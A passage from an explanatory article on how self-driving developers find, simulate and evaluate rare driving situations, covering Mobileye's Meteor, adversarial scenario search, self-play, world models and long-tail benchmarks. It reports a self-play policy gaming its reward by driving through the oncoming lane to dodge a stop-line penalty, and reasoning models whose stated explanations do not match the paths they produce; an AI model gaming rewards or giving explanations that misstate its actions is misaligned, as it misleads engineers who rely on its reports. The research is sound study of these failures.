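Training only on the hardest clips gave the fewest collisions on hard test clips but made the planner worse at staying on the road and following its route in easy clips.

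Training on a random 10% of the clips worked as well as training on all of them. Extra data could still help, because every version used the same network and the same number of training steps. Baniodeh and colleagues, also at Waymo, later found that larger models can make use of much more data.

The difficulty score also doesn't measure harm. In its training labels, scraping a parked car counts the same as hitting a pedestrian. Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding severity to the labels, which would bring the weights closer to probability times harm.

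### How Mobileye's Meteor works

Meteor, the tool Mobileye announced in May 2026, tries to find out why the driving software failed and then looks for more cases with the same cause. It runs on an index of millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words and gives scores for visibility, rarity and complexity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe five steps:

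1. **Hypothesis.** Meteor examines a failure on the training set and proposes a cause. In their example, a pedestrian detector seems to need a visible head, torso and legs, so it gives too low a score to people who are partly hidden.
2. **Query.** It writes searches that should find similar cases, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. **Retrieval.** It runs the searches, ranks the results again and keeps the most informative ones. If there are too few real examples, it can generate artificial ones.
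4. **Reproducibility check.** It tests the current model on these examples. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis.
5. **Retraining.** The examples go into the training data.

The check in step 4 is meant to discard one-off failures and labeling mistakes. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that Meteor is not intended to pursue "black swans", combinations of conditions so unusual that they are essentially unrepeatable.

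As described, the check doesn't confirm the cause. Partly hidden people are harder to detect than most objects, so the model's loss on them would be above average even if the hypothesis about heads and legs were wrong. A stronger test would compare that loss with the loss on fully visible people who are equally small and dark in the image.

Mobileye announced Meteor without publishing any measured gains. Neither the essay nor the announcement gives error rates before and after retraining or compares Meteor with simpler ways of choosing clips. The case for Meteor consists of examples and the signal-to-noise argument.

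### Training for the worst scenario

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the training objective behind Meteor scenario boosting. Let *θ* be the network's parameters, *s* a scenario such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and *G*(*s*) a source of varied examples of it. Let *L*(*s*, *θ*) be the network's average loss on examples from *G*(*s*). The objective is:

minimize over *θ* the maximum over *s* of *L*(*s*, *θ*)

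Meteor looks for the scenario with the highest average loss, training lowers that loss, and the search starts again.

The name comes from boosting, which Freund and Schapire developed in the 1990s. Classical boosting trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to the examples that earlier models got wrong, and then combines the models. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, classical boosting targets the largest loss on any single example, so one wrong label can make it fail.

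Suppose a mislabeled clip has a loss of 10, ordinary clips have a loss of 0.1, and clips of a fallen motorcyclist have an average loss of 3. A search for the clip with the highest loss returns the mislabeled one. If the other 199 clips in its scenario are ordinary, that scenario's average loss is only about 0.15, so a search for the scenario with the highest average loss returns the fallen motorcyclist.

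Scenario boosting is also close to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which prepares a model for the worst case among several possible mixes of data. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the average losses in different situations, DRO minimizes:

the maximum over allowed weights *q* of *q*₁*L*₁ + *q*₂*L*₂ + *q*₃*L*₃ + …

Standard training weights each situation by its frequency in the data. If DRO allows any weights that add up to 1, maximizing over them puts all the weight on the situation with the highest loss, which gives the same objective as scenario boosting. The main difference is that DRO usually starts with a fixed set of possible mixes, while Meteor keeps adding scenarios to the list.

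This objective ignores how common a situation is, which may go too far. A fallen rider and an airplane on the road get equal weight if their losses are equal, even if one is a thousand times as common. The objective also accounts for harm only if the loss does, so a harmless plastic bag could get more weight than a child.

Ambiguous scenarios are another problem. If half of drivers merge and half wait, even the best possible model has a high loss every time, so the search could keep returning to that scenario without improving anything. Developers could subtract the lowest loss that any model could reach, but they would have to estimate it.

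Some evidence suggests that pushing worst-case training too far raises the average failure rate. In an appendix, Bronstein and colleagues tested DRO on their ten difficulty groups. With weights kept close to the natural frequencies, the failure rate was 2.83%, compared with 3.28% for a random sample of the same size. As they allowed the weights to move further away, the rate rose to 3.25% and then 3.43%. In a second series, which sampled hard clips more aggressively, the most extreme setting reached 5.14%. These rates are averages over ordinary driving, and worst-case training is designed to trade average performance for better results on the hardest cases. Still, a planner that fails more often overall is hard to deploy.

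### Can a search find what nobody has named?

The main objection to all these methods is that a search finds only what a person or a model can already describe or flag. When asked at the 2021 talk whether Tesla could automate its triggers, Karpathy said that general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes" and that a person has to realize that entering a tunnel is a challenge, TechTalks reports. Mobileye's approach has a similar limit, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that Meteor's model can name.

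One reply is that vision-language models now name many of the rare situations themselves. They learn from far more than driving data, so they can describe an airplane on a road without any examples from the fleet. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua seem too optimistic, though, when they say that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". They give a handful of examples but don't estimate how much of the tail Meteor has covered, and a vision-language model may also fail to recognize some situations.

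Developers can use failures to find rare situations before they have a name for them. Interventions, disagreements and wrong predictions all flag a clip without anyone knowing what is in it. Meteor also starts from failures and works out a description afterward. This answers much of Karpathy's worry, because if the network keeps making errors at tunnel entrances, nobody has to think of tunnels first.

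But something still has to detect the failure. Meteor looks for failures by comparing the network's output with labels on the training set, and automatic systems produce many of those labels. If the detector and the labeling software both miss a dark object on a dark road, the comparison shows no error. A collision or a sudden swerve by the driver would expose the mistake, but if the car passes safely to one side, the clip looks like ordinary driving. People could check a random sample of unflagged clips to estimate roughly how much the filters miss, but a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event.

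Developers cannot find an event in fleet data if the fleet never recorded it. In 2021, Elluswamy gave the example of a couple and their dog running along a highway among fast-moving cars. Tesla considered this scene hard to find even with its fleet, so it built one in simulation.

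## Can rare situations be manufactured in simulation?

A developer who builds a dangerous scene in simulation doesn't have to wait for it to happen, and nobody gets hurt if the policy fails. The harder part is making the scene realistic enough that training on it improves driving on real roads. Developers create these scenes by altering recordings of real ones, searching for traffic that makes a planner fail, generating sensor data with a learned model, or having many simulated drivers learn by driving among one another.

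### Altering a recorded scene

The simplest method starts from a real drive. Software reconstructs the road and the vehicles on it, an engineer changes part of the scene, and the simulator computes what the car's sensors would have recorded. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) shows an edited clip in which a car that drove normally in the original recording overtakes and stops. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University used an image generator to add jaywalkers to camera images from 48 scenes.

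Altering a recorded scene, for example by adding a jaywalker, can make its training label wrong, because the recorded driver never had to react to the change. To get new labels, the Carnegie Mellon students had a rule-based planner drive through altered scenes, then discarded drives with collisions, jerky motion or lane violations. A policy that copies these drives probably won't handle emergencies much better than the planner did.

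Reconstructions also fail when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the original cameras never captured the view from there.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* includes an overtaking car as a demonstration, but its measurements concern a different problem, driving in a new area. A detector trained on real data from elsewhere scored 40.0 on real images from the target area. Adding synthetic data raised the score to 51.0, compared with 48.8 for training on real data from the target area.

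### Searching for traffic that makes a planner fail

An engineer can only alter scenes in ways that come to mind. A search program tries many changes and keeps the ones that cause trouble. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, describe such a search for cars with lidar:

1. Choose a recorded scene and a nearby vehicle that could get in the car's way.
2. Change that vehicle's speed and steering within physical limits. Reject any path that would hit another road user or cross the recorded driver's path at the wrong moment.
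3. Edit the lidar recording to match. This means removing the vehicle, filling in the background, adding the vehicle in its new position and deleting whatever it now hides.
4. Run the driving software on the edited data. Give the scene a higher score if the planned path leads to a collision.
5. Use the scores so far to choose the next change.

The most efficient version needed about 75 tries per scene. It raised the collision rate of one planner, P3, from 8.5% to 32.0%. The test was open-loop. Each plan lasted five seconds, and neither vehicle could react.

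The rule in step 2 keeps the recorded driver's path free of collisions, so that path can still serve as the label. But the label is then always what a driver did when nothing was wrong. Training on these scenes can teach a policy to keep to a safe path despite another car's presence, but it can't teach a swerve that the driver never made.

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, introduced a method called STRIVE, which changes all the surrounding vehicles together. It uses a model of traffic trained on nuScenes. The model represents each vehicle's next six seconds as a short list of numbers, and small changes to these numbers usually produce another plausible path. The search adjusts them to minimize:

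distance to the planner's car + improbability of the traffic + change from the recording + penalties for other collisions

The distance term gives the most weight to the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. The improbability term gives that vehicle almost no weight, because the traffic model's training data contained no collisions and a strong penalty made them hard to produce. The attacking vehicle therefore has much more freedom than the surrounding traffic, which stays fairly realistic.

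STRIVE then runs a second search for a path that would have avoided the collision, and discards the scene if it finds none. With a simple rule-based planner, the first search caused collisions in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% when the scenes were unmodified. The second search found a collision-free path for 86.8% of those collisions. Many of the remaining failures came from a design flaw, the planner's inability to change lanes.

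### Generating sensor data with a world model

A driving world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given the road layout, the other road users and the car's own movements. Many of these networks learn by removing noise that has been added to real videos. They then generate a new video by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by the requested scene. If the policy turns left, the next frames show the view to the left, so the model can support closed-loop tests.

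Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's route, the scene's layout and the behavior of other road users, or describe a scene in words. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a vehicle driving the wrong way. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

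The simulations in Waymo's announcement are demonstrations. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, or of whether the simulations improved its cars' driving.

In *M4World*, researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and their colleagues measured how well their model follows instructions (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The model lets an engineer specify each object's position, type and appearance. A vision-language model compared the generated objects with the pictures engineers had supplied and judged 62.7% to be the same object, compared with 13.4% for an older generator and 87.0% for real video.

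### Simulated drivers that learn from each other

In self-play, every road user in the simulation is a copy of the policy in training. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe GIGAFLOW, Apple's system for doing this on a very large scale:

1. Place up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at random on a map and give each one a destination.
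2. Give each a different mix of rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions, running red lights and so on. Most drive sensibly, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.
3. Let one network control all of them. It doesn't know the other road users' goals or rewards, so it has to cope with unpredictable ones.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and repeat.

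As training continues, most moments become uneventful. GIGAFLOW discards samples in which the action turned out about as well as expected, up to 80% of the total. This partly solves the problem Liu and Feng describe, in which ordinary examples drown out the rare informative ones.

One training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. Without training on any recorded driving, the policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. In a separate simulation, it averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. But all the other road users were copies of the same policy, set to prioritize safety, so this figure was measured in unusually cooperative traffic.

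Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size and trained on far less driving, so this was not an exact replication. The better policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians roughly as often as GIGAFLOW did. Most of the gap in scores came from other failures, such as leaving the route and running red lights.

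Some of these failures came from the reward. The simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line in its own lane on red, so the policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 inspected red-light violations happened this way. Most of the others involved cars that had already passed the line when the light changed, a case that CARLA counts differently.

GIGAFLOW also leaves out perception. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, and the simulator represents every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle. Its self-play can therefore produce rare interactions but not strange-looking objects. *Pictura* (2026) proposes giving each simulated driver a simple camera-like view without realistic textures. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images, but uses a form of DAgger instead of reinforcement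 learning.

### Pedestrians controlled by a language model

Another way to create unusual behavior is to describe it in words. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to control individual road users. Every two seconds, the model receives a role, such as a pedestrian chasing a hat into the road, along with a picture and a description of the scene. It chooses a direction, a speed and sometimes an action such as picking something up. A second network turns these choices into a realistic walking path.

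Annotators listed about 80 types of rare situation from their own driving experience. They removed those that depended mainly on appearance, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris, because the simulator couldn't reproduce them well. That left more than 50 types, including a child breaking free from a parent, a slow wedding convoy and people drying crops on half the road. The annotators made over 230 scenarios by placing each type in several recorded scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator for testing planners.

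Eight existing planners were tested without any extra training. The overall score combines progress and safety in each scenario, and a collision that is the planner's fault gives a score of zero.

| Planner | Type | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Hybrid | Rules plus learning | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM Closed | Rules | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
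| IDM | Rules | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 0.604 | 0.432 | 0.258 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

Four of the five learned planners scored below IDM, a simple formula for following the car ahead. Diffusion Planner made the most progress but had one of the lower safety scores. To save computing time, the researchers generated the pedestrians' paths in advance and replayed them for every planner, so the pedestrians couldn't step back from an approaching car. Some of the collisions might not have happened if they could react.

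In a second group of scenarios, the language model kept running during the test, so the road users could react. These scenarios required the planner to understand the situation well enough to, for example, obey a traffic officer or honk at a crowd blocking the road. IDM scored 0.353, and adding a language model to make these decisions raised the score to 0.389. A version that could also order the car to stop entered forbidden areas much less often, but it made so little progress that its score fell to 0.309.

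In ten types of scenario that the researchers could check automatically, the simulated people did what their role required 88.9% of the time.

### Does training on synthetic cases help?

The most direct evidence on driving comes from NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025). It trained a policy on 135,000 short real clips, plus about 600 real clips of sharp left turns and of vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. It then used a world model to generate versions of those extra clips with different weather, and tested the policy on separate real clips.

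Adding synthetic training clips equal to about 2% of the real ones reduced path error by 10.6% around vulnerable road users and by 6.5% on sharp left turns. Error on a general test set barely changed. This is a good result for so little data, but path error measures how well the policy predicts a recorded path, not whether it avoids a collision. The synthetic clips also changed the weather but not the traffic, so the policy learned from new images of the same maneuvers.

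The table compares this result with those of other studies. Lower is better for path error and collisions, and higher is better for detection.

| Experiment | Rare or difficult cases | General or ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, path error, vulnerable road users | 0.774 → 0.692 | 0.920 → 0.923 |
| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, path error, sharp left turns | 1.269 → 1.186 | 0.920 → 0.923 |
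| Cheng and colleagues, detection of tree-hauling trucks | 1.0% → 69.7% | 66.7% → 66.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, collisions | 32.0% → 17.7% | 8.5% → 7.3% |
| Rempe and colleagues, collisions | 68.6% → 51.4% | 4.6% → 6.0% |

Cheng and colleagues reported the largest gain. After they added 500 synthetic clips of trucks carrying trees to 50,000 real clips, the detector went from missing nearly all of these trucks to finding most of them. The result covers only one type of object, which they chose because the detector did so badly on it.

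The difficult cases in the last two rows are synthetic and come from the same kind of search as the training cases, so they are weak evidence about performance in real emergencies. The ordinary cases are real recordings, and on them the improvement in the AdvSim experiment was about five fewer collisions in 409 scenes. Training on real difficult scenes instead of synthetic ones gave a slightly lower collision rate, 7.0% compared with 7.3%.

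Synthetic clips also seem to help less than new real ones. In another NVIDIA test, a policy trained on 30,000 real clips and 90,000 synthetic versions of real clips had a path error of 1.183, and one trained on 50,000 real clips alone had an error of 1.182. Adding 90,000 synthetic clips therefore helped about as much as adding 20,000 real ones. Synthetic clips can still be worth using when real ones are hard to get.

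*OpenLongTail* (2026) reports a larger effect in closed-loop tests. Its model generates the missing side and rear views for videos filmed with a front camera. Fine-tuning a driving policy on these views raised its score on 53 simulated rare events from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real footage from all the cameras. This suggests that developers could use ordinary dashcam footage of rare events, although the test took place in simulation.

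### Do simulated road users behave like real ones?

A policy trained against unrealistic drivers may learn to avoid dangers that don't exist. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a search that had no learned traffic model. The attacking vehicles in STRIVE accelerated about half as hard and left the drivable area in 10.8% of scenes instead of 16.5%. So a traffic model makes the attacks more realistic, though some remain implausible.

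*SPACeR* (2025) argues that self-play policies trained only to maximize rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had already reported some evidence against this, since GIGAFLOW scored higher on a Waymo benchmark of realistic driving than several models trained on human data. *SPACeR* tries to make self-play more human-like by rewarding simulated drivers for resembling a model of human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of human driving data.

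*TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitating recorded drivers limits what self-play can explore. A simulated driver that closely resembles the recorded ones will rarely drive the wrong way or fall asleep at the wheel. Training for the long tail needs some drivers who behave badly in the ways real people do, and ordinary recordings contain few examples of them.

### Can a generator produce what it has never seen?

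World models also learn from data that contains few rare events. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* acknowledges that, as a result, generators often handle extreme weather and accidents poorly. It notes that Wayve responded by training its GAIA-2 model on 14,000 hours of driving video. More video of ordinary driving helps, but it has the same shortage of rare events that limits policy training.

To simulate situations its cars haven't encountered, Waymo starts from Genie 3, a model trained on a large and varied set of videos that goes well beyond driving. The model can therefore generate an elephant even if no Waymo car has encountered one. This approach is reasonable for the elephant's appearance, but less convincing for lidar, which general videos don't contain, or for how an elephant would react to a car.

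Cheng and colleagues found that training on general driving data did not give them reliable control over rare objects. They had to fine-tune the generator for each type of object, drawing half the clips from the few that showed it and half from ordinary driving. For many types, they had fewer than five clips. The generator can turn a few examples into hundreds, but someone still has to find those first examples. They also describe a version that needs only an edited first frame, which would let an engineer start from a picture of the object.

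### How often should a synthetic case appear?

A simulator can produce a rare event as often as developers want, so they have to choose how often it appears in the training data. As with reweighting, making rare cases too common leads to false alarms. If one in ten pedestrians waiting at the curb steps in front of the car during training, instead of one in 10,000, the car may brake for everyone at the curb.

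In the NVIDIA experiments, adding more synthetic data did not always improve detection. On Waymo's public dataset, adding one synthetic clip for every two real ones raised a vehicle-detection score from 0.446 to 0.459. Adding one for every real clip lowered the score to 0.439, below the score without synthetic data, although detection in extreme weather still improved. On one of NVIDIA's own datasets, the larger amount gave the better result.

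Rempe and colleagues found a similar conflict. When they chose one set of parameters for ordinary and difficult scenes together, the collision rate in ordinary scenes rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. They then gave the planner a separate "accident mode" and trained a small network to decide when to use it, based on the last two seconds of traffic. This brought the rate in ordinary scenes back to 4.6% and kept most of the benefit in difficult scenes, where the rate was 54.3%. This approach depends on recognizing danger early, which is harder for hazards unlike those in training.

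Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, let test results set the mix. Their system, AutoScale, sorts scenes into groups, trains a policy and scores it on each group in simulation. It then estimates how much the overall score would rise if each group had a larger share of the training data, and updates the shares:

new share ∝ old share × e^(*η* × estimated gain)

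Here *η* controls the size of the change. The system retrains the policy with the new mix and repeats the process. Ruan and colleagues report that this gives better results than ordinary mixing and uses fewer synthetic scenes.

But the overall score is an average over the test scenes, so a group that makes up 0.1% of them has little effect on it, however dangerous those scenes are. AutoScale therefore still gives rare situations too little weight, now through the test instead of the training data. To correct this, developers would have to weight each group's score by the harm that failures in it would cause.

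## How well do current driving models handle rare situations?

Several research groups have built tests from real recordings of unusual situations. The best models now usually plan a path close to one that people rate as good. They do worse on the hardest recordings, and their paths often don't match the reasoning they write out beforehand.

### How Waymo selects rare clips

Much of the evidence comes from a public Waymo dataset. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe its 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras. To estimate how rare such situations are, they ran their selection process on 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs:

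1. Automatic rules and a vision-language model kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. The rules look for events such as a cyclist losing control, debris in the car's path or a vehicle cutting in aggressively.
2. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,070 miles. That is about 0.03% of the total.

This is about one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so the dataset mostly samples the more common end of the long tail. The true share may be higher than 0.03%, because the reviewers checked only the data that the first step had kept.

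### The Rater Feedback Score

For each test clip, human raters pick the moment when the car has to make an important decision. A model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose three and score them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and normally loses 2 for being unsafe, illegal or late to react, and 1 for unnecessary braking or slow progress.

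The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with these three paths. A plan that stays within the tolerance region around a path gets that path's full rating. At 25 mph or more, the region extends 1 meter to each side and 4 meters ahead and behind at three seconds into the plan, growing to 1.8 meters and 7.2 meters at five seconds. At walking pace, these distances are half as large.

Outside the region, the score falls quickly. Let *d* be the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the tolerance, using whichever direction gives the larger result. For *d* above 1:

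score = rating × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

The calculation takes the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4. At five seconds, a plan 2.5 meters to the side of a path rated 10 has a *d* of about 1.4, which lowers its score to about 4.

Distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of a plan's quality in emergencies. Suppose the recorded driver stops 2 meters short of a fallen scooter. A plan that stops 3 meters later hits the scooter but has an error of only 3 meters. A plan that moves into an empty lane and keeps going is safe but may end 40 meters from the recorded position. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between distance error and the Rater Feedback Score across 19 models.

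The new score can give the lane change full marks if the raters included a similar path. But it can also give full marks to the plan that hits the scooter, because 3 meters is within the tolerance. The floor of 4 also makes serious failures hard to see in the average. A model that scores 8.5 on eight clips and fails completely on a ninth still gets a 4 for that clip and averages 8.0.

### Scores on the Waymo test

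Xu and colleagues first tested a simple planner built on Google's Gemini model, using internal clips similar to the public ones. Fine-tuning the planner on the long-tail training set raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22. Using more cameras raised the score to 7.30, and sampling several plans raised it to 7.39.

Other groups have done better on the public test, whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden. The best method in Waymo's paper, *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), was built from a small vision-language model and scored 7.986. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised the record to 8.079 with a model that states a short decision, such as "decelerate", before planning a path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, October 2026) reached 8.135, the highest published score it lists, with a modified version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The table also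 gives scores for Spotlight, a category of especially challenging clips.

| Model | Uses a language model | All categories | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, modified | Yes | 8.135 | Not reported |
| DriveMA, larger version | Yes | 8.079 | 7.169 |
| DriveMA, smaller version | Yes | 8.060 | 7.251 |
| RAP | No | 8.043 | 7.204 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 | 6.893 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.557 | 6.944 |

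Every model with a Spotlight score does worse on the Spotlight clips than it does overall. Recent progress has also been smaller on these clips. For example, reinforcement learning raised the smaller DriveMA's overall score by 0.167 but its Spotlight score by only 0.062.

The recorded path scores 8.13 on the validation clips, a separate set with public ratings. Rowe and colleagues treat this path as expert driving, and later papers label it "human driver". But Waymo's recordings mix manual and autonomous driving, so Waymo's own software probably produced some of the paths. Alpamayo's score of 8.135 comes from different clips, so it doesn't show that the model drives better than the recorded driver.

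Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim in *MindVLA-U1* that their model surpasses human drivers, with a Rater Feedback Score of 8.20 on the validation clips. It scores 7.87 on the hidden test. They attribute the gap to a different mix of situations, since the car is waiting in 20.2% of test clips and 7.6% of validation clips. That may explain part of the gap, but the model probably also trained on some of the validation clips it was scored on, because its final training stage used the Rater Feedback Score as its reward and Waymo released ratings only for the validation clips. That stage raised the model's validation score by 0.37 but its test score by only 0.10.

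### Do models act on their stated reasoning?

Alpamayo is a family of reasoning driving models. A vision-language model writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and a second network uses the scene and the explanation to plan a path. In principle, the explanation helps the model work out a response to an unfamiliar scene and lets engineers read why the car acted as it did.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tests whether a model's explanation agrees with the path it produces. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents and construction zones. To compare the two, a small text classifier extracts the steering and acceleration actions from the explanation, and simple rules extract them from the path.

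The paper also scores each path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with reference paths. A path like the expert's gets 10, driving at the wrong speed gets 7, ignoring the navigation instruction gets 4, leaving the road gets 1 and crashing gets 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to 2 points.

| Model | Path score | All actions match | Score if the car follows the stated actions | Score without reasoning |
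|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 | Not tested |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 | Not tested |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 | Not tested |

Requiring every action to match is a strict test, and 56% of Alpamayo 2's actions match when counted individually. Even so, the most consistent model fails to carry out at least one stated action in half of the scenarios.

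For eight of the ten models tested, scores rose when the researchers replaced the model's path with one calculated from its stated actions using a simple motion formula. The other two, both Alpamayo models, produced paths that were better than their explanations. Removing their reasoning hardly changed their scores, and making it nonsensical lowered them only moderately. An engineer therefore can't rely on Alpamayo's explanation to learn why the car took a particular path.

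The paper concludes that reasoning models handle these scenes better than conventional end-to-end models. That holds for Alpamayo and OneVL, but AutoVLA scored below UniAD, a conventional model that scored 3.29. The comparison used existing models with different training data, so the differences in scores may not be due to reasoning.

### Does language bring common sense?

Researchers hope that a vision-language model can interpret a burning car or a waving police officer even if no such scene appears in its driving data. The best evidence is how well Alpamayo transfers to new data. Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 on Waymo's data without changing the model, which had been trained on data from a different car with different cameras. They converted Waymo's images to suit it, and it scored 8.24 on 358 validation clips. The score rose to 8.30 when they added small networks that adjust how strongly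 the written reasoning affects the path.

But Alpamayo had also learned from a lot of driving, and general knowledge alone seems to help little. When Rowe and colleagues tested two general vision-language models without any driving training, the models scored 5.59 and 5.40 on a scale that starts at 4. Training the smaller one on recordings of ordinary driving in Japan raised its score to 7.74. Adding 11 hours of Waymo's clips of rare situations raised it to 8.12, though some of that gain probably came from adapting to American roads and Waymo's car.

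Language does seem to help during training. Without written explanations in its training data, Poutine scored 7.94 instead of 8.12. *nuReasoning* tested this more thoroughly on 20,000 clips from the robotaxi company Motional. The clips come with notes on where objects are, why the driver acted and what other actions would have risked. The planning score is:

collision score × road score × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded path)

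The first two terms penalize at-fault collisions and leaving the road. Training the same model with all three kinds of notes raised its score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100. Much of the gain came from matching the recorded path more closely. The score for this rose from 55.2 to 62.2, while the collision score rose from 94.9 to 96.3.

Models did not score better when they wrote out their reasoning while driving. In *nuReasoning*, a version with written reasoning scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while a similar version without it scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 20 meters in the extra time. Poutine also did slightly worse with written reasoning, scoring 8.08 instead of 8.12. Training on explanations may teach a network which parts of a scene matter, and the network can then apply this without producing any text.

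Alpamayo 1.5 scored only 50.45 on *nuReasoning* without training on its clips. This probably understates how well the model drives, because half of the weighted part of the score depends on similarity to the recorded driver. Its collision score of 90.3 was about the same as DiffusionDrive's, a planner that had trained on the dataset.

Driving performance also seems to depend little on language ability. When Huang and colleagues replaced their language model with one about half as good at answering questions about the scene, the driving score fell only from 7.94 to 7.91. RAP, which uses no language model, scores within 0.1 points of the best published result.

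Seo and Joa also ran a closed-loop test in AlpaSim, a simulator built from real drives. The original Alpamayo 1.5 passed 252 of 300 scenes and had 13 at-fault collisions. With its reasoning removed, it passed 243 and had 21 such collisions. The adjustable version passed 262 and had 7. This suggests that reasoning can help when the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. But each version drove each scene only once, so differences this small could be due to chance, and Seo and Joa don't present these scenes as especially rare.

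### Open-loop tests and clips chosen by language models

The Waymo, KITScenes and *nuReasoning* planning scores all come from open-loop tests. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing because realistic sensor simulation takes too many resources. The KITScenes score correlates with a closed-loop driving score at 0.59, more strongly than distance error does, but it leaves most of the variation in the closed-loop score unexplained.

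Strong results in simpler tests may not carry over to closed-loop driving. *DriveZero* (2026) presents the first end-to-end model to outscore the human driver on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users don't react to the car. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the same model averaged 46.6 out of 100, still the highest score in the comparison.

Language models also helped choose some of the clips. Waymo used Gemini to search for unusual objects for the Spotlight category, and another Gemini model to rate how rare the dataset's scenes are. The automated evaluator for *nuReasoning* was built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. People checked only the clips it scored at 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenarios.

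The tests contain scenes that a language model recognized as unusual, which could favor driving models built on similar technology. The Spotlight results show no clear sign of such an advantage, since RAP scores higher there than Poutine and AutoVLA. The larger concern is that the language model may pass over a dangerous scene because it doesn't recognize the danger. This concern also applies to searching fleet data.

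## Can a planner be made to take small risks seriously?

A policy that copies recorded paths has no explicit rule for how much risk a path may carry. A planner can have one if it predicts several possible futures for each path it considers, gives each future a probability, and rates how bad the outcome would be. Such rules can make a car slow down for a one-in-a-thousand danger. They help much less with dangers that hardly appear in the predictor's training data, because they rely on the predictor's probabilities.

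### Three ways to weigh a small risk

Suppose a car approaches a parked truck that might hide a pedestrian. Option A is to pass at normal speed, which has a 0.001 chance of a collision with a penalty of 1,000 and otherwise incurs no penalty. Option B is to slow down, which removes the danger but always incurs a penalty of 2 for lost time.

The most common rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If outcome 1 has probability *p*₁ and cost *c*₁, and so on:

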